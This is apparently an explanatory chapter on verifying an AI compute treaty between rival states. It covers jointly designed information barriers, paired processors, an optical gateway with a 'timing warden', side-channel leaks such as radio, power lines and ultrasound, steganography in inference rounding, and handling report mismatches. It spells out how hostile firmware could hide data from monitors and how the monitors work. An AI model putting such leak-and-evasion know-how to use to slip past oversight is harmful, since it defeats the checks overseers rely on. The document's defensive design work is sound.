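Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Cliff and colleagues describe it as the first such collaboration between a country with nuclear weapons and one without them. According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute that took part, its two subjects were information barriers and "managed access", the rules for letting inspectors into a sensitive site without exposing its secrets.

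Britain and Norway agreed on the design of a simple, battery-powered information barrier, and each built one prototype from cheap commercial parts. They had to avoid teaching Norway anything that would help it make a nuclear weapon, so they practised with radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain sending the inspectors.

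The project showed that two countries could build the same barrier from one agreed design. It did not settle how an inspector could confirm that the host's copy still matched the design, and the participants accepted that a barrier is useful only to the extent that both sides trust it. Britain and Norway are allies, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

Commercial parts make targeted sabotage harder, but modern ones are too complex for either side to examine fully. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed using very old processors instead. They built an information barrier based on the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. As with an old compiler, its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a use nobody had yet thought of. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine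 under a microscope.

This argument applies only to chips that really are old. Someone could alter a newly made 6502, or slip a counterfeit into old stock, so the two states would still need to buy from several sources and destroy samples.

A 6502 running at a million clock cycles a second could sign the treaty cluster's hourly reports. It would have 3.6 billion cycles between reports. A one-time signature built from hash functions needs up to about a thousand hash calculations, which leaves 3.6 million cycles for each, far more than it should need. The 6502 could not check what an AI chip was computing, so it could only sign a verdict that faster hardware had produced.

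### Two versions of the same program

Two rivals that can't write one program together can still agree on a specification and each write their own version. Aarne and Petrie suggest a device with two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device could lock itself if their outputs differed.

For the treaty cluster, both processors would receive the same measurements and challenge, and each would write the text of the report. A simple comparison circuit would release the report only if the two texts matched bit for bit. Each processor would then sign it with its own key, using a scheme that permits only one valid signature per message, and the verifier would accept only reports with both signatures.

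If the verifier's processor substituted one status code for another to leak a bit, the two texts would differ and no report would leave. The processor could still signal by causing a mismatch, but the inspected state would count the mismatch against the fault budget.

The method requires a very strict specification. If a chip both overheats and runs late, and the rules allow either fault code, two honest processors may choose different ones. Such mismatches would be a nuisance, but they would also reveal places where a single program could have hidden a message, before the system entered service.

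Neither side can supply the comparison circuit alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. As an example, they say this duplication might raise security costs from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. They expect firmware and logic designs to be easier to check after the fact than physical defences, so joint engineering may be most valuable for the enclosures. Cankaya and colleagues, by contrast, designed their data-centre gateway to avoid needing a jointly trusted processor.

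When two processors disagree, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of adding a third system, from a credible outside party, to similar equipment on a data centre's network. If two of the three agreed, investigators would know to start with the one that differed.

### Mistakes that both sides miss

Programmers working independently often make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. Several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

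This is less of a problem for planted leaks than for accidental ones, since the inspected state has no reason to copy the verifier's hidden message into its own version. But comparison can't catch a mistake in the specification. If the specification requires a field that reveals the model's size, both processors will fill it in correctly and the report will pass.

Harack and colleagues recommend developing parts of the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, because they expect that even the United States and China, working together, could overlook something. Publication would probably not help the most dangerous attackers much. Aarne and Petrie point out that these would be the participating states, which would know how the system worked anyway.

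### Exposing methods and delaying repairs

Joint work can itself expose secrets. Engineers who object to a piece of code show their rivals which kinds of attack they can recognise. Chip manufacturing is even more sensitive. Harack and colleagues expect leading chip companies and their governments to resist mutual inspection of production, because it could reveal the trade secrets behind their lead. A small signing processor made with older technology would reveal much less, and the two states could leave the AI chip out of the joint project.

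If every firmware release needs both states' signatures, either state can block a repair. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each release should expire after a period such as three months, to force everyone to update. A state could then threaten to disable its rival's chips by refusing to sign the next release. To prevent this, they propose letting some of the signatories extend the current release without the others. In a treaty between two states, that means either state could extend it alone. But a state could then publicly agree to stricter firmware while secretly extending the old version in some of its data centres.

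Compliance firmware allows a simpler rule, under which an expired release stops the reports but not the AI chips. Neither state could then shut down the other's computing by withholding a signature, and a secret extension would achieve little if the verifier accepted reports only from the latest agreed release. Extra inspections could cover a short gap in reports, but a long dispute would damage the treaty, so the states should agree beforehand how long reports may be suspended.

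### A partner who hides a flaw

A skilled partner can propose a weakness that looks like an ordinary technical choice. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generated random numbers from two published constants. Whoever chose the constants could have given them a secret mathematical relationship that made the output predictable to them, and nobody could tell from the constants alone whether they had.

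DES shows why suspicion alone isn't enough to judge a design. The NSA influenced its internal tables without publishing the reasons, and critics feared a backdoor. Cryptographers later learned that the tables protected against a form of attack that wasn't public when DES was designed, although the standard's short key did weaken it.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore require a detailed justification for every choice. If a contributor can't explain why its option is better than the alternatives, the other side can reject that option without having to prove bad intent. The two states can also generate any arbitrary constants jointly, just as they would a shared challenge. A clever engineer may still invent a convincing reason for a harmful choice, as the winners of the Underhanded C Contest did.

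The two states can reduce that danger by assigning each part of the firmware to the side that a flaw in it would harm more. The inspected state would write the code that composes and sends the reports, because a leak would have to pass through it, and the verifier would write the code that checks whether a workload complies. Each would then review the other's part. The verifier's code would still have access to secrets, but it could output only one of the few verdicts that the inspected state's code accepts.

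## Filtering reports through equipment the inspected state controls

Joint authorship can still leave a flaw in the firmware, so an inspected state may prefer to assume the firmware is hostile and control what it can send. Sorting the 64-chip cluster's reports and holding them until a fixed time already does part of this. Cankaya and colleagues go much further with a data-centre gateway that lets the inspected state check every bit the verifier's equipment sends, while the verifier can confirm that nobody changed anything on the way out.

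### One report through the gateway

The gateway's reports are hashes of all the traffic that leaves the data centre. The verifier can later pick a few of them and ask the owner to account for the traffic behind them. A processor that only the verifier trusts computes the hashes, so this processor handles customers' messages in readable form. A report takes the following route:

1. The verifier's processor collects a group of outgoing packets, say 100, computes their hash and sends it as pulses of light down a separate optical fibre.
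2. A splitter on that fibre diverts part of the light to the inspected state. The state's own computer hashes its record of the same packets and compares the two results.
3. A *timing warden*, which the inspected state controls, converts the pulses into electrical bits and sends them on with its own laser at a scheduled time.
4. A second splitter, beyond the warden, returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which checks that the warden passed on the same hash.
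5. Each state notes the time when the hash reaches it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that a timestamp from the processor itself would have spare digits that could hide a message.

| Step | What it removes | What the inspected state relies on | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Choice of content, since each group of packets has one correct hash | Nothing | Its own processor |
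| First copy | Wrong hashes | Its own computer and the first splitter | Nothing |
| Re-sending | Signals in the timing, colour or polarisation of the light | Its own warden | Nothing |
| Second copy | Changes made by the warden | Nothing | Its own processor and the second splitter |
| Noting arrival times | Spare digits in a timestamp | Its own clock | Its own clock |

The two states only have to agree that the optical parts are sound. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other. As Cankaya points out, it contains no transistors or firmware, and glass is easy to inspect. Optical isolators, which pass light in only one direction, prevent either state from using its copy of the signal to send anything back.

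In this design, the first copy exposes a wrong hash but doesn't stop it. A hash is 256 bits long, so a hostile processor could send an encryption key in its place, and the processor's owner could later blame a malfunction. The inspected state can prevent this by having the warden hold each hash until the comparison succeeds. The verifier then receives either the correct hash or nothing, and each missing hash counts against the fault budget.

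Even a correct hash can reveal the traffic it was computed from, because the verifier can hash guesses and look for a match. Language models typically have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could immediately identify a token that was hashed alone. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for bitcoin mining could try about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month, enough to find any meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together. The inspected state has to insist on one of these measures when it negotiates the format, because recomputing the hash would not reveal the problem.

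The gateway also rewrites the labels on ordinary traffic. When a server opens a connection, for example, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers. That choice can carry nearly 15 bits, so eighteen connections would be enough to leak a 256-bit key. The gateway sets padding to zero and replaces values that must be unpredictable with random numbers that the two states generate jointly. Cankaya and colleagues included this step to stop the inspected state from smuggling out results, but it would work equally well against hostile firmware in a network card.

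### Reports that the owner can't predict

The comparison works because the inspected state can read the hash and calculate what it should be. The state can do this for everything in the treaty cluster's hourly reports except the signature and status code, provided it can reach the verdict by running the same check on the same data.

The inspected state cannot make this comparison if the verifier's firmware encrypts a report with a key that the state lacks, because the state sees only random-looking bits. But the verifier needs only proof of who wrote the report and doesn't need to keep it secret from the chip's owner, so the firmware can sign the report and leave the text readable. If the two states want to hide the reports from other countries, the inspected state's warden can encrypt them after checking them. The warden would then choose any random values that the encryption needs, so the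 firmware could not hide data in them.

Reports sent through the gateway still need signatures. The verifier's processor can see whether the warden has changed a hash, but it sits in the inspected state's building, and its only line out runs through the warden. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel for such disagreements among the unsolved problems. If every report is signed, the verifier can detect a change at its own end without an alarm. As described earlier, the signature must either have a single valid value or use a jointly made nonce.

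If a verifier encrypted its reports and disclosed the key the next day, the inspected state would discover a leak only after it had happened, as with the delayed release of signing keys. Later disclosure is safer in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, because the inspected state holds the keys. If traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the gateway, the verifier's processor hashes the encrypted version. The owner stores the keys, and machines in a secure facility can decrypt a sample after the session ends. Whoever chooses the keys could hide a message in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them jointly.

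Results that nobody can recompute exactly are harder to check. AI chips round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so running the same request again can produce slightly different text. A checker has to accept small differences, and a sender can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier experiments. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, an inspected state with 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, or a terabyte in less than three days.

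The verifier could exploit the same tolerance. Suppose its firmware can alter an AI chip's calculations, and one of its agents has an ordinary customer account. At 0.1 bits per token, the firmware could hide a 256-bit key in 2,560 tokens of answers to that agent, or a few pages of text. An inspected state that filtered only the compliance line would miss this. It would also have to re-run samples of its customers' answers. Without these checks, the firmware could hide far more in each token.

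Cankaya argues that exact recomputation is possible if the owner records the chip model, the AI model's weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation with a model of four billion parameters, using an emulator that is not yet efficient. If the method works for the largest models, the inspected state would no longer have to tolerate small differences and could treat any difference as a fault.

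### Checks that need to see the data

A verifier cannot tell from a hash whether the traffic behind it was permitted, so some machine eventually has to examine the original data. Cankaya proposes doing this in a sealed room inside the inspected state's data centre. The room would hold three small computer clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. The verifier would send in the hashes it chose over a one-way line, and the owner would supply the matching data. All three clusters would check the data, and a verdict would leave the room only if they agreed.

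The verifier's cluster in this room would be programmable and would work directly on model weights and customer data, so Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so the inspected state could guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. The inspected state would prove on its own computers that a calculation was correct, and the verifier's equipment would never handle the secrets. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. That is too slow to check everything but could be fast enough to check small random samples.

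Checks inside an AI chip are harder to filter. The inspected state can split the fibres that carry network traffic, but the chip's processor and memory exchange data over tiny connections inside a sealed package. The state can intercept the finished report when it leaves the server, but it can't predict what the report should say because it can't copy the measurements that the firmware used. For these checks, it has to limit the firmware's choices instead, with a single verdict, few status codes and a fault budget.

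Some checks also depend on response times, which a warden can hide. In a *memory challenge*, the verifier asks a machine for the contents of unpredictable memory locations and measures how quickly it answers. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow answer suggests the data was not where the owner claimed. If a warden held every answer until a fixed time, the verifier would learn nothing from the delay. The verifier's timer would therefore have to sit inside the data centre, between the chips and the warden, and send out only "pass" or "fail". Most versions of this check need a probe very close to the memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe elsewhere on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

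### Radio, power lines and sound

A warden controls only the line it sits on, but firmware can also make a computer emit signals by changing the load on its components. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, collected measurements of these channels. The table shows how long each would take to leak a 256-bit key at the reported rate.

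| Path | Extra hardware needed to transmit | Bits per second | Time to leak a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | No | 100,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| Power cable, by varying a processor's load | No | 1,000 | A quarter of a second |
| Magnetic field at 1.5 metres, through a metal cage | No | 40 | 6 seconds |
| Ultrasound through 6 metres of air | Yes | 180,000 | 1.4 milliseconds |
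| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | Yes | 17 million | 15 microseconds |

The first three paths matter most for hostile firmware because the firmware could use components already in the server. The firmware would still need a receiver nearby or on the same power line, and the inspected state controls access to the building.

MIRI was concerned with the opposite direction, in which the owner smuggles data past the verifier's monitors. It recommends several layers of defence:

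- sheet-metal enclosures around groups of racks, with filters on the power cables;
- jammers that drown any signal in noise, and sensors that listen for signals that should not be there;
- gaps or soft mountings between racks, so that vibrations can't pass from one to another;
- a tank where cooling water falls through air, which interrupts both sound and electrical signals in the water;
- unannounced inspections, including some that take equipment apart.

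MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. It comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has yet tested a prototype.

An inspected state could not adopt this plan unchanged, because the verifier would install the sensors. They include radio antennas pointed at the racks, which would give hostile firmware a receiver a few metres away. Cankaya would let such sensors send the verifier only an alarm, and would let both states inspect them. The inspected state would also need to pass the alarms through its warden and count false ones against a budget.

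MIRI's tolerance for leaks is also far too generous for a state that is protecting keys. It accepts a few thousand bits a second, because at 5,000 bits a second a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak. The Shannon–Hartley theorem shows how much stronger the defences would have to be to protect a key. It gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

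C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the width of the frequency band and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. To keep a one-gigahertz band below 1,000 bits a second, the defences must make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. To make leaking a 256-bit key take a year, they must weaken the signal by a further factor of about 120 million.

Blocking radio signals is difficult but may be possible for a small room. MIRI notes that some enclosures built to an NSA specification weaken these signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. Such enclosures are expensive to combine with the cooling, power and cables that thousands of AI chips need. For the main halls, the inspected state would have to rely more on distance and on controlling who and what comes near the chips.

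### The case against jointly trusted chips

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust, partly because hardware trojans are hard to rule out. Even a device that only copies network traffic needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits. Nuclear researchers spent three decades looking for electronics that both sides could trust and, in Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". New chips also take years to develop, while Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, built from parts already on sale.

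This argument is convincing for AI chips but weaker for a small processor that only signs reports, which the two states could make from simple parts and check by destructively testing samples. The gateway's advantage is that neither state has to trust the other's processors. Each state still needs processors that it trusts itself, and Cankaya accepts that securing their supply can take years.

Cost is unlikely to be a decisive objection. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hard drives to store a year of outgoing traffic would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Labour and disruption could cost more than the drives. By MIRI's figures, taking apart ten racks for a thorough inspection could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

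The lack of testing is a more serious weakness. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the gateway in software at about 39 million bits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built wardens that work at that speed, but each was designed for one operator who trusted it. Cankaya wrote or co-wrote the designs of the gateway and the wider system, as well as the survey of physical leaks, and asks outside specialists to look for flaws in them. They have not yet done so on real equipment, so the case for the gateway still depends largely on one research group's reasoning.

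Replacing trust in chips also means relying more on guards. The gateway is useless if somebody can run an extra cable past it or swap a splitter for one that contains electronics. Cankaya expects continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the building and everything they touch. A verifier could try to recruit a guard or an inspector, so Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another.

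The verifier may also object that the gateway controls only what leaves the data centre, so the inspected state could run a forbidden training job and use the result inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and propose more monitors on the links between servers. Those would still reveal less than firmware inside the chip, which is why Baker and colleagues rated on-chip checks highest for transparency. If the verifier won't accept a treaty without such checks, the inspected state will have to run some of its rival's firmware, and the gateway can only limit the damage that firmware does.

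### After a mismatch

When two hashes differ, the comparison doesn't show why. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, the software may have a bug, or somebody may be cheating. Cankaya warns that dismissing mismatches as malfunctions would give a cheater a ready excuse, while treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement through false alarms. Cankaya compares treating every mismatch as a violation to the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

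The hope that cheats can be deterred draws on *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010). Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants followed the rules and only studied what they received, or that they would do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell defined a *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught, and argued that this describes many political and diplomatic settings. They measured protection by a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest side must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*.

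They could achieve this much more efficiently than complete security. In their main protocol, one side prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them, much like destroying a random sample of chips. With ten copies and a similar precaution for the inputs, ε is about 0.9.

Deterrence works best against cheating that must continue for a long time. A verifier that faced a 50 per cent risk with each hidden message would have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting caught within ten messages. But a verifier that can fit a whole key into one false hash needs to cheat only once, and it keeps the key even if it is caught. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing. They compared the weaker version to letting bank robbers keep the money. An inspected state gets the weaker protection if it only examines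 copies of the hashes, but it comes close to the strictest version if a warden holds each hash until the comparison succeeds.

A state that expects a war or plans to leave the treaty may care little about its reputation, so it may not behave like a covert adversary. Cankaya also notes that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only the methods that work reliably. A low detection rate in public tests would therefore be a poor guide to how often real attacks are caught.

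Cankaya wants the two states to test the system for common false alarms and then agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends by attributing a mismatch to error or malice. The details are left open. For a hash that fails the comparison, the steps might be:

1. The warden withholds the hash, and both states record a fault.
2. Both processors hash the stored packets again. If they now agree, the warden releases the correct hash.
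3. If they still disagree, a processor from a third party hashes the same packets, which shows which of the two is wrong.
4. Both states seal the faulty processor and replace it with a spare that they have already tested.
5. A neutral laboratory examines the sealed processor.

The wrong hash can help an investigator work out what caused the mismatch. A hundred packets of 200 bytes contain 160,000 bits, and a computer can flip each bit in turn and hash the result in seconds. If one of these hashes matches the wrong one, a single memory error would explain the mismatch, although a hostile processor could have imitated that error. If none matches, the processor may have failed in some other way, or it may have sent an encrypted message in place of the hash.

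If the inspected state can't produce the data behind a hash during an audit in the sealed room, Cankaya would count that as the state's failure, since it was responsible for keeping the data. If the data matches the hash but re-running the calculation gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the calculation or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. A deliberate disagreement could send the verifier one bit, so the number of disagreements needs a limit too.

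Anyone with the packets can calculate the correct hash, so an investigation can usually establish which device was wrong. A fault code from inside an AI chip, however, may concern a condition that lasted a millisecond and left no trace, so the treaty should specify what happens when nobody can find the cause. For example, the inspected state could replace the chip and continue reporting until it used up the fault budget, then suspend the firmware while human inspectors took over.
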